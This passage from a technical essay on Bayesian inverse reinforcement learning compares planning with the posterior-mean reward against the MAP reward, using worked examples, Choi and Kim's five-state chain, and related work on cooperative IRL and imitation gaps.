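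A small example is enough to refute the claim. From state A the agent can move to $x_1$ or $x_2$, and from state B to $y_1$ or $y_2$. It then stays where it is forever. A and B themselves pay nothing, and the discount factor is 1/2, so the value of A or B equals the reward of the state the agent moves to. Two reward functions are equally likely:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
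| First reward | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The mean-optimal policy moves from A to $x_1$ and from B to $y_1$. Under the first reward it loses nothing in A, but in B it gets 0 when it could have had 2. Under the second reward it loses 2 in A and nothing in B. There is only one non-zero loss in each case, so the norm is 2 for every $p$. The four policies compare as follows, with the losses in A and B in that order:

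| Policy | Losses under first reward | Losses under second reward | Expected loss, $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, y_1$ (mean-optimal) | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1, y_2$ | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| $x_2, y_1$ | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| $x_2, y_2$ | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For $p=2$, the second policy has an expected loss of $\tfrac12\times 0 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2^2+3^2} = 1.80$, which is lower than the mean-optimal policy's 2. Both of its losses occur under the same reward. A sum counts both losses, but the maximum counts only the larger one, so losses under the same reward add less to the expected loss than losses spread over the two rewards. The ranking changes at about $p=1.51$.

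A randomised policy does even better when loss is measured by the maximum over states ($p=\infty$). If the agent picks $x_1$ and $y_1$ with probability 0.6 each, its loss is 1.2 in both states under both rewards, so its expected loss is 1.2. For $p=1$, its expected loss is 2.4, which is higher than the mean-optimal policy's.

The claim still fails for $p=2$ if the square root is dropped from the norm. Suppose that in a single state one action is better than the alternative by 1 with probability 0.8 and worse by 3 with probability 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the alternative, so it is the mean-optimal choice. But its expected squared loss is 1.8, while the alternative's is only 0.8.

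The claim does hold for every $p$ if the learner takes the expectation before the norm, because the mean-optimal policy has the smallest expected loss in each state, and lowering these losses cannot raise their $p$-norm. In the example, its expected losses are 1 in both A and B, while the second policy's are 1 in A and 1.5 in B.

The mean-optimal policy's expected loss is also bounded under the original measure. In an environment with $n$ states, the largest loss is at most the sum of the losses, and the sum is at most $n$ times the largest. Because the mean-optimal policy minimises the expected sum, its expected largest loss is at most $n$ times the lowest that any policy can achieve. For $p=2$ the factor is $\sqrt n$. These bounds are weak when $n$ is large, but they rule out unbounded failures like the MAP learner's.

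The error matters little for most applications. An agent usually starts in one state, or in a state drawn from a known distribution, so its expected loss is a weighted sum of the losses in each state. Ramachandran and Amir used $p=1$ in their experiments. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also summed the loss over states, noting that this sum is proportional to the expected loss when all starting states are equally likely. Their reviewers objected that other weights might rank the methods differently. Different weights can change the order of two other policies, but the mean-optimal policy always ranks first because it has the highest expected value in every state.

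A designer who wants a guarantee that covers all starting states at once would naturally choose the maximum, but couldn't rely on Theorem 3.

### Later uses of the theorem

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models apprenticeship as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In the learning phase, the robot watches the person act. In the deployment phase, it acts alone and gets no more evidence about the reward. The paper extends Ramachandran and Amir's result to show that the robot's best policy is then the one optimal for its mean estimate of the reward function.

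"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which the reward is $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1-\theta$ for each staple, with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose the person makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as if $\theta$ were 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the mixture and 15 for the paperclips.

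The MAP estimate is not unique in this game because the posterior is flat. This is harmless if the person makes two staples, since every value of $\theta$ below 4/9 favours making 90 staples. But if the person makes one of each item, the posterior is flat between 1/3 and 2/3. Its mean is 1/2, so the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. A robot that picked one of the tied MAP values at random would make 50 of each only a third of the time, and would otherwise make 90 of one item, worth 45 on average.

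*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies the theorem to a robot that takes orders from a fallible person. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot updates its posterior and decides whether to comply. An action's reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ is a list of the action's features and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The robot's choices don't affect later rounds, so it should maximise the current round's expected reward, $\phi(a)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, which is the reward under the posterior mean. The robot could follow every order, so if its posterior is correct, acting on the mean does at least as well on average as always obeying.

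Milli and colleagues treat the MAP estimate, which they credit to Choi and Kim, as an approximation to the posterior mean that is easier to compute. They prove that a robot using any estimate that converges to the true weights eventually gains as much as it would by acting on the mean. On this view, ease of computation is the MAP estimate's main attraction, and the robot loses the most by using it instead of the mean when it has seen few orders.

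Ramachandran and Amir's proof covers finite sets of states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous states and actions, where a policy's value is an average over random paths. If returns are bounded, averaging over paths first or rewards first gives the same result, so a policy's expected return is still its return under the mean reward.

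They use this result to justify a method that never computes a posterior. They train a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of a given state from examples of somebody's behaviour. Because the training minimises squared error, the predictions converge to the posterior mean reward, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network. By the theorem, the resulting policies then approach the highest expected return that the observed behaviour allows.

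A network trained only to estimate rewards accurately also learns the right reward for planning, which connects Ramachandran and Amir's two arguments for the mean. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards.

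### When the guarantee applies

The expectation in the theorem is an average over the learner's posterior, so the guarantee depends on that posterior being accurate. In the three-action example, a learner that gives reward 1 a probability of 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.9 picks B and gets 8, although A has an expected value of 9. An error does no harm there if the learner's probability and the one the evidence supports are both between 0.2 and 0.8, because B is the best choice under either.

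One source of error is a wrong model of the expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person who wants the robot to do well may have reason to depart from expert behaviour. Suppose that a paperclip is worth $\theta = 0.49$, a staple is worth $1 - \theta = 0.51$, and the robot expects the person to maximise the immediate reward. The best immediate choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 immediately, and the robot's choice is worth 4.1 more. The robot's inference is wrong, but in this case it leads to the better action. In general, demonstrations designed to teach may mislead a learner that interprets them as ordinary attempts to maximise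 reward.

A wrong value for the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person gives good orders, has a similar effect. Milli and colleagues found that it can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, but not those of a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate. In their model, the likelihood depends only on the product of the coefficient and the reward weights, so doubling the coefficient halves the maximum likelihood weights without changing which action has the highest estimated reward. With a prior over the weights, the MAP estimate doesn't generally scale this way, so a wrong coefficient can change the robot's actions.

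The proof also requires value to be linear in the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention a nonlinear objective, in which an agent collects gold coins in a maze and its utility is the logarithm of the number it carries out. The average of the logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average, so the mean number of coins isn't enough to choose a policy.

The learner must know the transition probabilities too, because value isn't linear in them. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9, and is equally likely to be a type that always stops after one step or a type that never stops. Its value is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an average of 5.5. If the learner replaced the two types with an average machine that has a 50% chance of stopping after each step, the learner would calculate a value of only 1.82. When beliefs about rewards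 and transitions are independent, the mean reward still gives the correct expected value for a fixed policy, but the learner has to average the value over the possible transition functions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that finding the best policy is then harder.

Minimising expected loss also assumes indifference to risk. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) describe planning for the mean reward as one option, but argue that safety-critical uses may call for a policy that is close to optimal with high probability. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) also use a posterior over rewards to plan in new environments, but they plan cautiously in case the terrain includes something the designer never considered, such as lava.

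Finally, the mean-optimal policy is guaranteed to be best only if the learner can't find out more about the reward while it acts. If it could learn which reward was true before choosing between A, B and C, it would get 10 instead of 8, so a policy that gathers information first can do better.

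## Can the mean reward contradict the expert?

Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean because it averages over rewards that contradict the expert's behavior. A posterior built on the Boltzmann likelihood gives some probability to every reward that the prior allows, including infinitely many under which the expert's actions would be mistakes. All of these affect the mean, so the best policy for the mean reward may differ from the expert's, even if the learner has seen the expert act perfectly in every state.

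They argue that the MAP reward is more robust than the posterior mean because rewards inconsistent with the expert's behavior can't move the posterior's peak if they lie elsewhere, however many there are. They also expect a search for the peak to usually end inside the reward optimality region of the expert's policy.

### The five-state chain

Their example has five states in a row, from $s_1$ on the left to $s_5$ on the right. Action $a_1$ moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Action $a_2$ always returns it to $s_1$. The discount factor is 0.9 and the true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best policy is to take $a_1$ everywhere, which tends to move the agent towards the large reward at $s_5$. The learner is given that the three middle rewards are 0 and has to estimate the other two, $r_1$ and $r_5$, from demonstrations of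 the best action in every state. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Assume that an agent that would move off either end stays where it is. If it always takes $a_1$, the values of the five states satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} V_1 &= r_1 + 0.36V_1 + 0.54V_2 \\ V_2 &= 0.36V_1 + 0.54V_3 \\ V_3 &= 0.36V_2 + 0.54V_4 \\ V_4 &= 0.36V_3 + 0.54V_5 \\ V_5 &= r_5 + 0.36V_4 + 0.54V_5, \end{aligned}$$

where 0.36 and 0.54 are the two probabilities multiplied by the discount factor. The solution for the first two states is

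$$V_1 = 2.7397\,r_1 + 1.8705\,r_5, \qquad V_2 = 1.3952\,r_1 + 2.2169\,r_5.$$

In $s_1$, action $a_2$ leads back to $s_1$, while $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays in $s_1$. Action $a_1$ is therefore at least as good as $a_2$ when $V_2 \ge V_1$, which means $0.3464\,r_5 \ge 1.3445\,r_1$, or $r_5 \ge 3.88\,r_1$. The conditions for the other four states are weaker, so the reward optimality region of the expert's policy is a triangle that covers about 13% of the unit square.

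Similar calculations give the best policy for the rest of the square. As $r_5$ falls relative to $r_1$, returning to $s_1$ becomes the better choice in more and more states:

| $r_5/r_1$ | States where $a_2$ is best | Share of the unit square |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.88 | None | 13% |
| 3.09 to 3.88 | $s_1$ | 3% |
| 2.49 to 3.09 | $s_1$, $s_2$ | 4% |
| 1.67 to 2.49 | $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | 10% |
| Below 1.67 | All five | 70% |

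Choi and Kim first used normal priors with a variance of 1, centred on the true rewards of 0.1 and 1. With these priors, the best policy for the posterior mean took $a_2$ in $s_1$. With a uniform prior, it took $a_2$ in both $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best policy for the MAP reward matched the expert's under both priors. The true reward of $s_5$ is 10 times that of $s_1$, but according to the table, the ratio of their mean rewards must have been between 3.09 and 3.88 with the normal priors and between 2.49 and 3.09 with the uniform prior.

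The error more than halves the value obtained from $s_1$. An agent that takes $a_2$ there never leaves, so it collects 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.00$. The expert's policy is worth 2.14 from the same state. The next table gives the true value of each policy from each starting state. Its last row is for a noisy expert that follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$.

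| Policy | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ everywhere | 2.14 | 2.36 | 2.93 | 3.86 | 5.20 |
| $a_2$ in $s_1$ only | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.62 | 3.67 | 5.04 |
| $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.14 | 3.37 | 4.81 |
| Boltzmann expert, $\beta = 1$ | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 3.57 |

The learner gets $s_1$ wrong because the demonstration there is weak evidence. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the loss from a single mistake, and taking $a_2$ once in $s_1$ before going back to the best policy loses only 0.114. With $\beta = 1$, an expert with the true reward would therefore take $a_1$ in $s_1$ only 53% of the time, so seeing $a_1$ there hardly helps the learner rule out rewards that make $a_2$ slightly better. The full loss of 1.14 is ten times as large because the agent repeats the mistake on every step.

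### How the priors affect the example

Choi and Kim stress that the posterior mean leaves the region even though they centred the prior on the true reward. But the rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, and truncating the normal distributions at these limits moves their means. The prior mean rises from 0.1 to about 0.47 for $r_1$ and falls from 1 to about 0.54 for $r_5$. At these means, $a_2$ is best in all five states. The joint prior still peaks at the true reward, (0.1, 1).

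With this prior, the MAP learner can't fail. Raising $r_1$ increases the value of $s_1$ more than that of any other state, because an agent elsewhere has to reach $s_1$ before it can collect the reward. Raising $r_5$ increases the value of $s_1$ the least, because $s_1$ is furthest from $s_5$. A lower $r_1$ and a higher $r_5$ therefore make $a_1$ more attractive relative to $a_2$ in every state. The likelihood is highest at the corner (0, 1) for any positive $\beta$. The prior peaks at the true reward, (0.1, 1), so a MAP learner would return that reward even without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the MAP reward has $r_5 = 1$ and $r_1$ between 0 and 0.1, which is well inside the region.

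The uniform prior is a fairer test because it has no peak. With this prior, the MAP reward is (0, 1), which sets the small reward at $s_1$ to zero but still makes the expert's policy optimal. However, the uniform prior favors some policies over others. Before any demonstration, it gives a 70% probability that $a_2$ is best everywhere and a 13% probability that $a_1$ is.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a uniform prior over a box of rewards can be biased between policies in this way, and they object that it then encodes knowledge the learner doesn't have. Their alternative prior bounds the optimal values and the differences in value between actions, instead of the rewards. It makes every deterministic policy equally likely in the environment where the expert acts. For an expert who never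 errs, the average of the consistent rewards under this prior is, after rescaling, 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. Planning with this average in the same environment reproduces optimal behaviour.

The result also depends on $\beta$, whose value is not in the text of the 2011 paper or of Choi and Kim's 2015 paper, which repeats the example. With $\beta = 0$ and a uniform prior, the demonstrations have no effect and the mean is (0.5, 0.5), for which $a_2$ is best everywhere. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the posterior becomes uniform over the triangle and the mean approaches (0.086, 0.667). The ratio is then 7.8, so the mean-optimal policy is the expert's. The mean enters the triangle at some $\beta$ between these extremes.

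More data would have a similar effect. If the expert always takes $a_1$, the posterior concentrates around (0, 1) as the number of demonstrations grows, for any positive $\beta$. The posterior mean then approaches the MAP reward, and the disagreement disappears.

### Agreement and expected value are different goals

The chain is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the policy optimal for the posterior-mean reward has the highest expected value under the posterior. Choi and Kim test instead whether a policy matches the expert's and is optimal for one particular reward.

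Suppose the learner also considers the reward $r_1 = 0.5$, $r_5 = 0.8$. Staying in $s_1$ would then be worth 5, while taking $a_1$ everywhere would be worth 2.87 from $s_1$. If this reward and the true one, (0.1, 1), were equally likely after the demonstrations, staying would be worth 3 on average and taking $a_1$ everywhere 2.51. The learner should therefore stay. Staying would lose 1.14 if the reward is (0.1, 1), but moving would lose 2.13 if it is (0.5, 0.8).

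The theorem proves that a MAP learner can't earn more on average than a posterior-mean learner if the calculations are exact, the true reward is drawn from the prior in each trial, and the demonstrations come from the assumed noisy expert. A single trial in which the MAP learner earns more is therefore not a counterexample.

The expert in the chain also behaves differently from the one the likelihood describes. If $\beta$ were 1, as in most of the 2015 experiments with a fixed $\beta$, a Boltzmann expert choosing once in each of the five states would take $a_1$ every time with a probability of only 19%. Its value from $s_1$ would be just 1.05 (see the table). The policy that takes $a_2$ only in $s_1$ does slightly worse than this Boltzmann expert from $s_1$ and considerably better from the other four states.

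Bajgar and colleagues (2025) point out that an apprentice that plans with the expected reward will differ from a noisy expert and, with enough knowledge, can earn more than the expert, because it has no reason to copy the inferior actions the expert sometimes takes. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) likewise judge an apprentice by its expected return, or by a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, rather than by how closely it matches the expert.

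Choi and Kim themselves came to prefer value as a measure. In 2015 they scored each learned policy both by the value it lost and by how often it failed to predict the expert's action. They found the value loss more informative because it also reflects how bad each wrong action is. They made an exception for cases where the learner must learn its model of the environment from data, since errors in that model can distort the calculated values.

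Predicting the expert is sometimes the real goal. The same paper uses IRL to predict the routes of taxi drivers in San Francisco, and a policy that outperformed the drivers by taking other roads would predict their routes poorly. However, the best prediction under the posterior comes from computing the expert's action probabilities for each reward and averaging them over the posterior. A learner that predicts from the MAP reward alone ignores its uncertainty about the reward.

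### When the mean has to agree

The objection can't arise if the expert is known to be optimal and the learner sees its action in every state. The only rewards left in the posterior are then those in the reward optimality region, which all satisfy the same linear inequalities, each of the form $h \cdot R \le 0$. Their average satisfies these inequalities too:

$$h \cdot \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[h \cdot R] \le 0.$$

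The region is therefore convex, so it contains every weighted average of its points. The posterior mean is one such average, so the expert's policy is optimal for it.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, begin with this noise-free case. They assign a Gaussian prior to the rewards and a likelihood of 1 if all the expert's actions are optimal and 0 otherwise. The posterior is that Gaussian cut off at the region's boundaries. Finding its peak is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The peak is the point in the region closest to the prior mean, with distance measured by the prior's variances and correlations.

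In this setting, the MAP reward can be less reliable than the posterior mean for recovering the expert's policy. If the prior mean is outside the region, the MAP reward is the closest point on the boundary, where another action is just as good as the expert's. In the chain, a Gaussian prior centred on (0.5, 0.5) with equal variances gives a MAP reward of about (0.15, 0.59). The ratio is exactly the critical 3.88, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie in $s_1$, and the learner might pick either. The posterior mean is strictly inside the triangle, where $a_1$ is better. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the MAP reward is 0 everywhere and all policies tie.

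The expert doesn't have to be perfect for the set to be convex. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) considers an expert whose expected reward is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. It represents a policy by its feature totals $\mu$ and a reward by weights $w$ on those features, so that the policy's value is $\mu \cdot w$. The consistent weights satisfy

$$\mu_E \cdot w \ge \mu \cdot w - \epsilon$$

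for every achievable $\mu$, where $\mu_E$ belongs to the expert. These conditions are also linear in $w$, so the average of all the consistent rewards satisfies them too. The best policy for the average may differ from the expert's, but the expert's is within $\epsilon$ of it under the average reward.

The learner also doesn't need to know what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes an optimal expert by its discounted visit counts $d_e$ for each state and action, starting from a known distribution of initial states. A reward $r$ is consistent if $r \cdot (d_e - d) \ge 0$ for the counts $d$ of every other policy. These inequalities are linear too, so the consistent rewards again form a convex set, and the expert's policy remains optimal from the same starting states under the posterior mean.

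Even an expert who makes frequent mistakes causes no contradiction if the learner knows its action probabilities exactly in every state. Under the Boltzmann model,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The left-hand side is known, so the learner knows how much worse each action is than the best one. Call this difference $A(s,a)$. Every consistent reward then has the form

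$$R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s'),$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state. Averaging two of these rewards simply averages their functions $V$ and leaves $A$ unchanged. All the consistent rewards, and their mean, have the same best actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding result for their own average, which they call the reward centroid. If the model of the expert is correct and the learner knows the expert's policy, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward.

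### Too few observations of a noisy expert

After only a few observations, a noisy expert's choice probabilities are still uncertain, and the posterior still includes rewards with different best actions. Suppose an expert chooses once between actions $a$ and $b$. Under reward 1, $a$ is worth 1 and $b$ is worth 0. Under reward 2, $a$ is worth 0 and $b$ is worth 10. The two rewards have equal prior probability, and $\beta$ is 0.1, which describes a very unreliable expert.

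The expert picks $a$. The probability of this choice is 0.525 under reward 1 and 0.269 under reward 2, so the posterior probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34. The mean reward is 0.66 for $a$ and 3.39 for $b$. A learner that plans with the mean reward therefore picks $b$, while one that plans with the MAP reward picks $a$, like the expert.

The first learner has taken the demonstration into account, which lowered its probability for reward 2 from 50% to 34%. But a mistake would be ten times as bad under reward 2, so the learner should pick $a$ only when reward 1 is more than ten times as likely as reward 2. Each time the expert picks $a$, these odds increase by a factor of 1.95. They reach 7.4 after three such choices and 14.5 after four, when the mean-optimal policy picks $a$, as the expert does.

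The effect of inconsistent rewards on the mean depends on their total probability and how much is at stake under them, not on their number. This is true even if there are infinitely many. The MAP learner is guaranteed to agree with the expert only if the MAP reward is consistent with the expert's choice, and it may not be. If the prior probability of reward 2 had been 70%, its posterior probability after one choice of $a$ would have been 54%, and the MAP learner would have picked $b$ too.

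### A choice that the learner doesn't see

The mean reward can contradict the expert even when every reward in the posterior is consistent with the expert's behaviour. Suppose an expert can stop and collect 1, or go right to a junction where it must choose between $x$ and $y$. The learner sees the expert go right but doesn't see its choice at the junction. Either $x$ is worth 10 and $y$ is worth −10, or the reverse, with equal probability. There is no discounting.

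| Policy | Value if $x$ is good | Value if $y$ is good | Value under the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right, then choose $x$ | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Go right, then choose $y$ | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The expert knows which branch is good, so it can get 10 by going right under either reward. Under the mean reward, $x$ and $y$ are both worth 0, and the best policy is to stop. Stopping is also the right decision for a learner that can't tell $x$ from $y$, since going right would earn it 0 on average.

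The mean contradicts the expert here because the rewards consistent with the behaviour no longer form a convex set. Choi and Kim's explanation, that the mean includes rewards inconsistent with the behaviour, doesn't apply. Going right is optimal if either $x$ or $y$ is at least 1. The points (10, −10) and (−10, 10) both meet this condition, but their midpoint (0, 0) doesn't. If the demonstration had also shown the expert choosing $x$, the consistent rewards would have been those with $x$ at least 1 and at least as large as $y$. Those conditions are linear, so the mean would have satisfied them. Without that observation, the consistent set is the union of two convex regions, one for each way the expert might have continued.

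The MAP reward isn't unique when the two possibilities are equally likely. If $x$ is good with probability 0.51, the MAP learner goes right and chooses $x$. Its first action matches the expert's, but its expected value is $0.51 \times 10 - 0.49 \times 10 = 0.2$, compared with 1 for stopping. The mean-optimal policy goes right only if the probability that $x$ is good is above 0.55 or below 0.45.

A learner could instead take, in each state, the action that is most likely to be optimal. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) use this rule for a provisional policy that helps decide which demonstrations to request next. In this example, the rule would produce a poor final policy. Going right is certain to be optimal for someone who knows the reward, so the learner would go right and then have to guess because it doesn't know the reward.

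The example resembles an imitation gap, in which the expert can observe something the learner can't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe but leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn a doubtful fruit around to inspect it, but nobody has demonstrated this because people don't need to.

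Their main illustration has two doors, one with gold worth 10 behind it and the other with a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the other door. A naive imitator sees experts open both doors about equally often and picks one at random, for an average reward of about −45 before discounting. If the agent can first listen, which reduces its reward by 1, and always hears correctly, it can get about 9. The hidden fact here is about the environment, not the reward, but copying fails for the same reason. In the $x$ and $y$ example, finding out which branch is good before deciding whether to stop would raise the learner's value from 1 to 10, so the information is worth 9 to it.

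Vuorio and colleagues infer a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations, then add a prior for the cost of exploratory actions that the expert never takes. Their agent plans with the resulting mean reward while tracking its uncertainty about the environment. In their experiments, it explores when there is an imitation gap and otherwise learns to act optimally from the demonstrations.

### When to follow the expert anyway

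The best reason to prefer the expert's policy is that the noise model may be wrong. A learner that copies the expert completely, in the same environment, gets the expert's value regardless of the true reward or the correct $\beta$. The mean-optimal policy is best only on average, and only if the prior and likelihood are right. If the expert in the one-choice example never makes mistakes, its choice of $a$ rules out reward 2. But a learner that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ still picks $b$ and gets 0 instead of 1.

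Choi and Kim's 2015 experiments show that whether a learner improves on its expert can depend on the noise model. In one set of gridworld tests, the expert picked at random among actions whose values were within a fixed distance of the best. When that distance was large, every learned policy lost less value than the expert's. In another set, the expert looked only a few steps ahead, and none of the learned policies did better than the expert. Choi and Kim explain that this expert acts optimally up to its horizon and randomly after that, whereas the learners assumed the same level of error over an infinite horizon. Their own MAP method also failed to beat this expert, so using the MAP reward didn't make up for the wrong noise model.

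A learner can include some of this distrust in its posterior. Suppose that, in the one-choice example, it gives probability $q$ to the expert being infallible and $1-q$ to the noisy model with $\beta = 0.1$. After one choice of $a$, the odds of reward 1 against reward 2 are

$$\frac{q + 0.525\,(1-q)}{0.269\,(1-q)}.$$

These exceed 10 when $q$ is above about 0.68, and the mean-optimal policy then picks $a$. Someone who trusts the expert this much can follow it and still maximise expected value. But the calculation covers only the alternatives the designer thought of, and a confident departure from a careful expert may be a sign that the model has left something out.

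A designer who insists on agreement for this reason still doesn't need the MAP reward. If the learner has seen the expert's action in every state, it can discard the rewards outside the region and average the rest. In the chain with a uniform prior and a very large $\beta$, the mean reward is then (0.086, 0.667), whose best policy is the expert's. The learner could also copy the expert directly if it knows the whole policy. In the $x$ and $y$ example, it has seen only the first move. Copying that move without knowing the second is worth 0 on average, compared with 10 for the expert and 1 for stopping.

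## Scale, temperature and equivalent rewards

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its best policy, and neither does potential shaping. If a learner uses the posterior mean, shaping one of the candidate rewards doesn't change its decision either, but multiplying one by a positive number can.

### Multiplying a reward by a constant

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions. Its posterior gives probability 0.6 to the rewards (1, 0) and 0.4 to (0, 1), where the first number is the reward for action 1. The mean is (0.6, 0.4), so the learner picks action 1. Doubling the second candidate to (0, 2) doesn't change which action is best under it. But if the probabilities stay the same, the mean becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the learner picks action 2. The MAP reward is (1, 0) in both cases.

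The theorem behind the mean-optimal policy takes into account the size of the rewards as well as their order, so a wrong choice loses twice as much reward under (0, 2) as under (0, 1). The change would look arbitrary if the numbers only encoded which action is better.

A fixed β makes this difference observable. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, an advantage of one unit in $Q^*$ makes the better action $e^\beta$ times as likely as the other. Doubling a reward therefore changes how well it explains the data, and its probability can't stay the same. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 could have come from equal priors and one observed choice of action 1, with $e^\beta = 1.5$ (β of about 0.41). If the second candidate is $(0, c)$, the probability that the expert picks action 1 under it is $1/(1+1.5^c)$:

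| $c$ | P(expert picks action 1) under $(0, c)$ | Posterior of $(0, c)$ | Mean reward | Mean-optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.60, 0.40) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.34 | (0.66, 0.68) | 2 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | (0.72, 0.83) | 2 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.16 | (0.84, 0.81) | 1 |

Doubling the reward is still barely enough to change the decision. At $c = 5$, an expert with that reward would pick action 1 so rarely that the evidence against it outweighs the higher stakes. The learner could avoid this issue by rescaling all candidate rewards to the same size before averaging, but that would assume the stakes are equal under each.

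### Trading β against scale

Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, and so doubles $Q^*$. The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on the product $\beta Q^*$, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that in competitive games with noisy players, if β is unknown, we can't tell from behaviour whether the rewards are large and the players unreliable, or the rewards are small and the players reliable.

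With a flat prior over all rewards, the MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, so a wrong β only rescales it, as in Milli and colleagues' model of a robot that takes orders. Suppose an expert picks $a$ over $b$ in three out of four choices. The likelihood is highest when the probability of $a$ is 3/4, so the estimated reward of $a$ is $(\ln 3)/\beta$ higher than that of $b$. The difference is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2, and $a$ ranks higher in both cases.

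The posterior mean would also keep its direction when β changes, because changing β only stretches or shrinks the whole posterior, but under this flat prior the mean doesn't exist. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Boltzmann likelihood unchanged, so the posterior is equally high along an infinite range and can't be scaled to total 1. Ramachandran and Amir suggest this prior as a way to avoid setting a maximum reward.

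A prior with bounds or a finite variance solves this problem, but it also sets a scale for the reward, so the direction of the posterior mean can depend on β. In the five-state chain with a uniform prior, for example, the policy that is optimal for the posterior-mean reward changes with β, while the MAP reward is the same for every positive β. This favours the MAP estimate when β is a guess.

The advantage can disappear when the prior isn't flat. Suppose the prior for the reward of $a$ is normal with mean 0, the prior for $b$ is normal with mean 1, and both have a variance of 1. The learner sees the expert pick $a$ once. If $d$ is the reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, its posterior density is proportional to

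$$\frac{e^{-(d+1)^2/4}}{1+e^{-\beta d}}, \qquad\text{which at } \beta = 1 \text{ is proportional to}\qquad \frac{e^{-d^2/4}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}}.$$

The second expression is symmetric about zero, so at β = 1 the MAP estimate and the mean are both zero and the two actions tie. Both estimates favour $a$ when β > 1 and $b$ when β < 1. A MAP learner with this prior is exactly as sensitive to β as one that uses the mean.

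More data makes β matter less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. A wrong β then only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which preserves the ranking of all policies. No other error in the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. If the learned reward only has to yield the right optimal policy, the model also works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

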